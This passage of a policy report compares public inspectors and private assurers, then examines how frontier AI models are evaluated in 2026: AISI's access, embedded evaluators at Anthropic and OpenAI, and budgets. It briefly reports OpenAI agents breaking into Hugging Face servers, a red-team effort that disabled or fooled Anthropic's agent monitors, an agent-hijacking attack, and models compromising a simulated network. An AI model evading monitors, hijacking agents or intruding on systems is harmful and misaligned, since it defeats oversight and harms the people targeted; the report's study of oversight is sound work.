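A public body is less likely to lose customers when the law requires them to use it. The FSS had no such protection, so a police force could weaken it by sending samples to a cheaper laboratory. Boeing can't replace the FAA with another regulator, and an audit firm can't avoid the PCAOB and keep its listed clients. But legislators can remove this protection. English councils could not reject the Audit Commission's choice of auditor until Parliament abolished the Commission, and the PCAOB was nearly abolished too.

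Independent funding has similar limits. The FSS depended on income from sales and could not keep operating when it lost them. The PCAOB's compulsory fee removes that danger. But the amount of money also matters. Boeing did not control the FAA's budget, yet the FAA had too few specialists to follow what Boeing was doing.

The cases give less support to the idea that a public body must keep doing its own testing. OSHA's arrangement is the most stable, though OSHA does not test products, and the PCAOB finds faults without repeating whole audits. The FAA could examine anything it liked, but this did not help while its staff were unaware that MCAS had changed. Public bodies seem to need their own testers most when the product is new and standards are unsettled. An OSHA auditor can compare a laboratory's work with a published test, whereas the FAA had no routine test that would have revealed the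 danger in MCAS.

In the stable arrangements, one public body knows who the private providers are, can inspect their work and can exclude those that do it badly. This condition fits the five cases better than any of the others. After the FSS closed, the Home Office lacked data on much of the market, and the regulator lacked legal powers for years. The Redmond Review found that nobody was in charge of council audit.

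Even a strong overseer can lose the power to discipline private providers if too few of them remain. The forensic regulator would find it hard to shut out Eurofins, because the police have hardly anywhere else to send their samples. American officials face a similar difficulty with the four firms that audit most large listed companies. A government that wants to discipline private assurers therefore needs several of them, or public staff who could take over the work of one that failed.

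### How far the comparison reaches

Five cases cannot show how often private provision weakens public inspection, and three of these became well known because something went badly wrong. A longer list that included credit ratings or food inspection might look different.

The cause is also hard to establish. Ministers closed both English bodies during deep spending cuts that could have damaged forensic science and council audit even if the bodies had survived. Scotland is a possible comparison for forensics because it kept a public service, which the Lords committee praised for how it separates scientists from police investigators. A fair test would compare errors and delays in the two systems over the same years, for similar crimes.

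Frontier AI differs from all five fields in that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. As Stein and colleagues argued, this may keep the testing feasible for a public body. But it also gives each company a great deal of influence. If one of six leading developers stopped working with AISI, the institute could lose sight of a large part of the field, whereas a police force that stopped using the FSS was only one of 43.

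Because it changes so quickly, frontier AI looks more like MCAS than like a power tool. OSHA can rely on laboratories partly because a good test for an overheating motor stays good for years. AI tests go out of date much faster, so a public body that only approved private testers' procedures could easily approve outdated ones.

Private laboratories could hire the FSS's scientists and buy the same equipment, so they could eventually offer police most of the same tests. Private AI assurance firms would find it much harder to match a public institute that can use classified information about what foreign hackers or weapons programmes are trying to do. AISI and its American counterpart also have public funding, so they could keep their budgets if developers took their models elsewhere, though they would have less to test.

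Secrecy also makes poor private work harder to notice. Anyone could count the English councils' late audits, but a careless test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might produce a reassuring report on time, with the details withheld for good reasons. Randox's false reassurance also came from an accredited laboratory, and checking it meant going back to stored blood samples. The AI equivalent of those samples would be a preserved copy of the tested model.

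## Which evaluators get access to frontier models, and on what terms

One sign that private assurance was eroding public evaluation would be private evaluators gaining access to new models while public institutes lost it. Autumn 2026 looked a little like that. AISI reportedly missed several important models in September, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators more access than before in October and November.

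### How AISI lost early access and regained it

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026, without first letting the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that comparable American organisations did get the model.

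On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports a senior official's explanation that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld its model, so the evidence for these two models is weaker than for Mythos 5.1.

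The White House had asked for American testers to go first and allies later. If the company launches the model during that delay, AISI misses the pre-release test entirely. AISI can still test the model after launch, but too late to warn the developer before customers start using it.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the missing model in September to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a fair defence if AISI sees every model that makes such a jump, but it can't know how large a jump a model makes until it tests that model.

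The Astra test is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the official's claim about every new frontier model, but American testers may have finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it too.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Business Times). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and announced it in a speech on 12 October. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing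 Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit).

AISI had also limited its own testing that September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident it reported in August, and could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October. Even with access to all three models, AISI could not have run its full set of cyber tests on them at once.

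### What public testers find when they have a model

AISI's cyber tests show what the British government would lose without access to frontier models. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

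The hardest of these, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. AISI did not plant a route to the protected systems, so a model had to find one itself.

AISI published the results of the cybersecurity simulations on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. De Zoete said AISI had expected the simulations to challenge models for much longer.

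These results overstate the immediate danger in some ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The simulated company had no security team, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

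The government could still act on the findings. AISI shared them with the prime minister before publication, and the NCSC told British organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. According to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI therefore had early access to at least one important model after the difficulties of September.

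The American institute has also found problems that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute's testers found two unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates software for its user. The testers first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker. They later combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

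### Six days at OpenAI

Until autumn 2026, private evaluators mostly worked from outside the companies whose models they examined. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its findings before publication.

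METR had met similar limits in an earlier pilot. It tried not to invite comparisons between the participating companies, and it concluded that future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public. A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could silently leave the process at any time.

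In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nonprofits, rather than a public body, carried out the outside investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to examine internal records related to the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

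The team was two people from METR and one from the other nonprofit. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

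Their report in late August still gave the public a detailed account from people outside OpenAI. But the company decided whom to admit and for how long. A public investigator with legal powers could have stayed until the work was finished and demanded records the company preferred not to show.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that day that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

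Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA). Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

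Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. These publication rights are much stronger than those METR had at OpenAI in June. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

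Other evaluators get less, because Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio began here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions.
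3. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in it at the launch.

Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic had chosen in September, was at an early stage with more limited rights.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have procedures that have been examined for decades, whereas six people at Anthropic would struggle to keep up with the internal documents. Bank examiners also represent the state, and a bank can't end the arrangement. John Strand, another practitioner quoted in the article, welcomed the access as the kind of oversight people had been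 asking for. Both men could be right, since six people may find serious problems in the areas they reach but learn little about the rest.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with its evaluators, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

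OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

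OpenAI answered that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, but Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that it did not say what the further breach was. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI punished legitimate cooperation or a real leak.

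The dispute could make evaluators' work harder whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know what a colleague did wrong has a reason to tell METR as little as possible. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

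OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said that they supported its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
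- Transluce assesses the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length and, with the news reports, makes it possible to compare them with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
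|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI approves each member of some teams |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Systems seen | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Varies by task; may include selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records; no internal Slack |
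| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Apollo talks to approved staff and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others; Transluce sees approved researchers |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute removals in public | Confidential information; at Apollo, not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |
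| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports from Apollo; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored a warning from its monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI considerable influence over findings that rest on what employees say.

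Critics judged the agreements against Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the tasks were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. Without access to Slack, the assessors also can't read what staff say to one another. Korbak called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

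Some of the critics have interests of their own. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones also criticised the terms, and its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. But the main objections concern terms that OpenAI or its assessors published. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an auditor would normally do.

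OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is more access than METR had in June, and thezvi welcomes the pilots as a first step, but they still don't amount to the access Altman promised.

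### What governments know and what embedded evaluators see

Governments can combine a test result with knowledge that private evaluators lack. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh judged it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He based this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. A private evaluator could have built a similar simulation, but would have known less about how it compares with British companies' real networks. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it can draw on classified information about hostile states.

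Governments can also compel companies to act, even though AISI and its American counterpart can't. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it wouldn't volunteer. In October Trump's AI task force told developers they must report security incidents. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. These governments have used or claimed the power to punish companies, learn about incidents and restrict access to models, but not to put a public evaluator inside a developer.

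Embedded evaluators see how a company makes and uses a model. AISI usually receives a model shortly before release and tests what it can do. It would not normally see how the model behaved halfway through training, which alarms the company's monitoring system raised, or how employees used a version that was never released. METR can examine much of this at Anthropic, and Apollo's task is to find out whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use.

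Private evaluators and public institutes cannot easily do each other's jobs. METR could not tell Anthropic which foreign intelligence service was trying to steal its models. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra could not show whether OpenAI's managers had listened to their safety staff, however skilful the test was.

### Rivals for access or separate causes

AISI was regaining access to frontier models as private evaluators gained it, so the dates fit poorly with the idea that they took its place. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI, and 11 days later Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators. Narayan announced that AISI would have its access back on 12 October, three days before Anthropic announced METR's terms. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November, at about the time OpenAI signed its four agreements.

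AISI's loss of access in September and the growth of embedded evaluation also seem to have had separate causes. The White House reportedly wanted American authorities to test American models before foreign ones did, and Mythos 5.1 went to no organisation outside the United States, public or private. If any testers gained at AISI's expense, they were another government's. Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, so the link between that decision and the White House is an inference. But the company's launch post said that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report.

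Rivalry could still develop because a company has limited time before a launch and a limited number of engineers to answer evaluators' questions, even though it can give copies of a model to any number of evaluators. A clear sign of rivalry would be a company turning AISI away and citing its embedded evaluator as the reason. None of the reported explanations for September included that reason.

Some private evaluators, however, already have deeper access than public institutes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named a public institute among its first embedded evaluators. If the most important evidence increasingly comes from training runs and internal use, AISI could receive every model on time and still know less about the companies than METR does.

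## Budgets and staff on the public and private sides

In August 2026, two months before its researchers got office space at Anthropic, the nonprofit METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CAISSI, the American public institute, gets $10 million a year. METR's total is about seven times as large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the $71 million is pledged money that METR may spend over several years.

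### Yearly budgets and one-off pledges

Britain has published the most detailed figures. DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at $161 million. This agrees with the Associated Press report on ABC News that CAISSI's allocation is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

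That ratio probably leaves out new money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. It didn't say how many years the money would cover, but it did say that a smaller sum for another institute would last three. If AISI spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year, and CAISSI's allocation would be about one-thirteenth of that. A reorganisation could also change these plans. Computer Weekly reported that a junior minister said in July 2026 that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but AISI still described itself as part of DSIT in November.

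Press reports sometimes put totals and yearly budgets side by side. A New York Times profile, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reported that AISI had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and that CAISI would receive about $10 million that year. The £360 million can't be a yearly figure, since AISI's planned budget for 2026–27 was £60 million. The 48-to-1 ratio between the two reported figures therefore doesn't show how much more Britain spends each year than the United States.

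The best yearly figures for METR come from its 2024 tax filing, which ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* summarises. METR received $13.6 million in contributions that year and spent $8.2 million. Its spending is easier to compare with a public budget, because donors may have meant some of the contributions for later years. By spending, METR in 2024 was slightly smaller than CAISSI is now.

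METR has almost certainly overtaken CAISSI since. Spread over three years, the $71 million in pledges would come to about $24 million a year. Even if METR raised nothing else, the pledges would have to be spread over seven years to fall to CAISSI's yearly level. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced an earlier award of about $17 million, its share of a $38 million project with RAND, a research organisation.

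| Body | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | Upper limit for one year, fiscal 2026 |
| AISI | £66 million | Budget for one year, 2025–26 |
| AISI | £240 million | Planned total for the four years to 2029–30 |
| AISI | £120 million | Additional money announced in October 2026, with no period given |
| METR | $8.2 million | Spending in one year, 2024 |
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions in one year, 2024 |
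| METR | About $71 million | Commitments raised during six months of 2026 |

Other nonprofits have also raised money, but not all of it pays for testing models for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and runs a well-known mathematics benchmark. Its *Support us* page lists a $22.7 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. AVERI, Miles Brundage's organisation, had raised $7.5 million when it launched and wanted $13 million for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI campaigns for audits, so its budget adds little capacity to test models.

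Some of METR's money is public. METR lists AISI among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. AISI also says its work includes more than £15 million in grants. Public bodies therefore chose to fund part of the growth on the private side.

### Who hires whom

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to the New York Times profile. METR had around 35 a few months later, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000. CAISSI's entire allocation would pay about 20 people at that rate.

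METR's pay seems to have risen quickly. The highest-paid employee listed in its 2024 filing earned $243,560, although actual earnings are not fully comparable with the top of an advertised range. In an appeal for donations, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, especially because of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. She later told Business Insider that METR had substantial funding but was short of talent.

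Developers are attracting other kinds of expert too. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists several academics who had joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who went to OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Another attraction is that people inside a developer can see things that outsiders can't.

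Some people have moved the other way. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that the economist Tom Cunningham had joined from OpenAI. AISI has recruited from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

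None of these people left a public institute for a private evaluator. A short list of well-known names can't rule out such moves, because junior testers' job changes rarely make the news. ABC News reported departures from CAISSI but not where the staff went, and the centre's repeated changes of director could explain some of the departures.

Even a real loss of staff would matter less if the institute kept benefiting from their work. Suppose an experienced tester leaves AISI for a developer. Much of what she learns there will be confidential. If she goes to METR instead, she may publish her methods, and AISI can use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that METR had released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, to the public, and that at least one government unit uses it. AISI would get much less back if she joined a commercial firm that kept its methods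 secret.

Temporary placements can also help both sides. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026 trying to get past the software that watches the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour, and managed to disable or fool existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic learned about weaknesses it could fix, and METR learned how a developer's monitoring works in practice. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. So far these placements have mostly been between developers and nonprofits. AISI benefits only to the extent that METR can publish the results or share them with it.

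Placements also take up scarce staff. If METR still had around 35 employees in October, the six who went to Anthropic were about a sixth of its staff. METR now has the money to hire more people, and AISI is an obvious place to recruit them, so METR's fundraising has probably increased the risk that AISI will lose staff to it.

### A worked example of drift

A simple formula gives the share of models that an institute can test:

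coverage = testing budget ÷ (number of models × cost per test)

Suppose an institute has £12 million a year for testing. Developers release 20 important models a year and a thorough test costs £600,000, so the institute can test them all. A few years later, developers release 40 models a year, and each test costs £900,000 because testers need harder tasks and longer runs to find out what the models can do. Testing all 40 would cost £36 million. The institute still has £12 million, which pays for 13 full tests, or about a third of the models.

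To keep testing every model, it would need three times its old budget. If its budget instead rose by two-thirds, to £20 million, it could test about 56 per cent of them. AISI's budget would rise by the same proportion if the new £120 million covered three years.

The formula overstates the problem in some respects. The institute could run a cheap automated test on every model and save the thorough tests for those that do surprisingly well. At £100,000 each, automated tests of all 40 models would cost £4 million, leaving £8 million for eight full tests. The institute would examine fewer models thoroughly, but it would look at all of them. This would be worthwhile if the automated tests identified the eight that most need a full test.

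An institute that tests only a third of models may still catch most of the danger if it chooses the most capable ones. The cost per test can also fall when testers reuse their work. AISI can cheaply rerun its Zero Energy simulation, but the newest models now succeed every time, so AISI will have to pay for a harder one to measure further progress.

The formula is too optimistic in other ways. Money doesn't help an institute that has no access to a model, as AISI found in September, or that can't hire people who know how to test it. Public institutes also spend part of their budgets on research and advice, so a figure such as £60 million overstates what they can spend on testing.

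### Whether private growth held public budgets down

DSIT's 2025 plan for AISI resembles the flat budget in the example. The department explained that the money reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations". Rising prices alone would make £60 million buy less each year.

General austerity doesn't explain the plan very well, because DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation. It planned to more than double the yearly budget of ARIA, an agency that funds ambitious research, from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. DSIT didn't cite private evaluators as a reason either, and it published the plan in October 2025, before METR raised its $71 million and almost a year before the White House Accord. British ministers were already promoting the private assurance market by then, so they could have been counting on others to do some of the testing,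 but nothing in the plan suggests this.

The increase a year later is stronger evidence against the idea. In autumn 2026 private evaluators had more money and better access than before, and the British government still gave AISI another £120 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase a "win", because the technology trade association had asked for it in its Budget submission. The same Budget added £60 million to a scheme that buys new technology from British companies, including for AI security and assurance. Public testing and private assurance did not compete for a fixed sum, at least in this Budget.

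In Europe, a lack of public capacity seems to have encouraged private funding, rather than resulted from it. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, argues that the European AI Office has the power to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity. It recommended $500,000 for the nonprofit FAR.AI, which is developing tests for the Office that check whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 for Apart Research, which is running such tests. Founders Pledge was appealing for money, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, and the sums are small. But donor funding could become a substitute for public capacity if the Commission got used to it and saw less need to hire its own testers.

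In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only allows Congress to provide the money later. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISSI needed. The committee's chairman also supported more money but didn't want the higher figure to endanger the bill.

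Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many critical technical experts CAISSI could hire. A larger budget might therefore not bring a matching increase in testers. In Roll Call's account of the debate, nobody argued that private evaluators made the spending unnecessary.

But that debate took place three months before the Accord, so it can't show whether legislators will now cite the companies' promise of outside auditors as a reason to refuse CAISSI more money.

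## Whether payment by the developer distorts private findings

A legislator who relied on private auditors instead of giving CAISSI more money would have to trust those auditors to report bad news about the companies that hire them. Under a client-pays arrangement, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds serious problems may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Economists have studied how much this matters in factory pollution audits, bond ratings and car inspections, where they can compare an auditor's finding with a second measurement or with what happened later.

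### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that came under this rule. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed their audits in four ways:

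- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

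The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Engineers also checked a sample of these factories and found that 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most. Duflo and colleagues think this happened because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories now expected the regulator to find out.

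Low prices were already a sign of the problem. Factories that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. A very low price could be a similar warning in AI. Brundage and colleagues put even their most limited kind of audit at $300,000 or more, so if an auditor charges $30,000, the buyer should ask what is being left out.

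The researchers made the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough. Without the repeat visits, a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor.

Checking an AI evaluation is also harder than checking a chimney. If an evaluator reports that a model can't help with a cyberattack and a second team gets it to help, the first result was wrong. But if the second team also fails, both may have missed a way to get the model to help. Repeat tests are therefore better at exposing a careless evaluator than at confirming that a careful one was right.

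### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but by the early 1970s cheap photocopying had made them easy to share, and the agencies began charging the companies that issued bonds instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were still paying S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to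 gain from a better rating.

Moody's ratings of the same bonds make it unlikely that the economy or the bonds themselves explain the rise. S&P's higher ratings could still be accurate, because agencies consider a company's private information only when the company pays, and S&P may have learned something reassuring. But that would not easily explain why the increase was limited to the bonds with the strongest conflicts of interest.

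A fifth of a category is a modest distortion. A similar distortion in AI would often make little difference, but it would matter when a model was close to a threshold at which the developer had promised to add safeguards or delay a release.

Having someone other than the developer pay can also create a conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research suggesting that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. Business customers who paid for AI evaluations might have similar preferences. For example, a bank that had already built its services around a model would not want an evaluation to find that it should stop using it.

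The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers for ratings is better than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. This shows that the agencies could still rank the securities by risk, but they could have done that and still rated nearly all of them too generously. A government deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know more than how it ranks against other models.

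### When testers compete

Plans for licensed private verifiers rely on competition to improve the tests, but evidence from other fields is mixed on whether it does.

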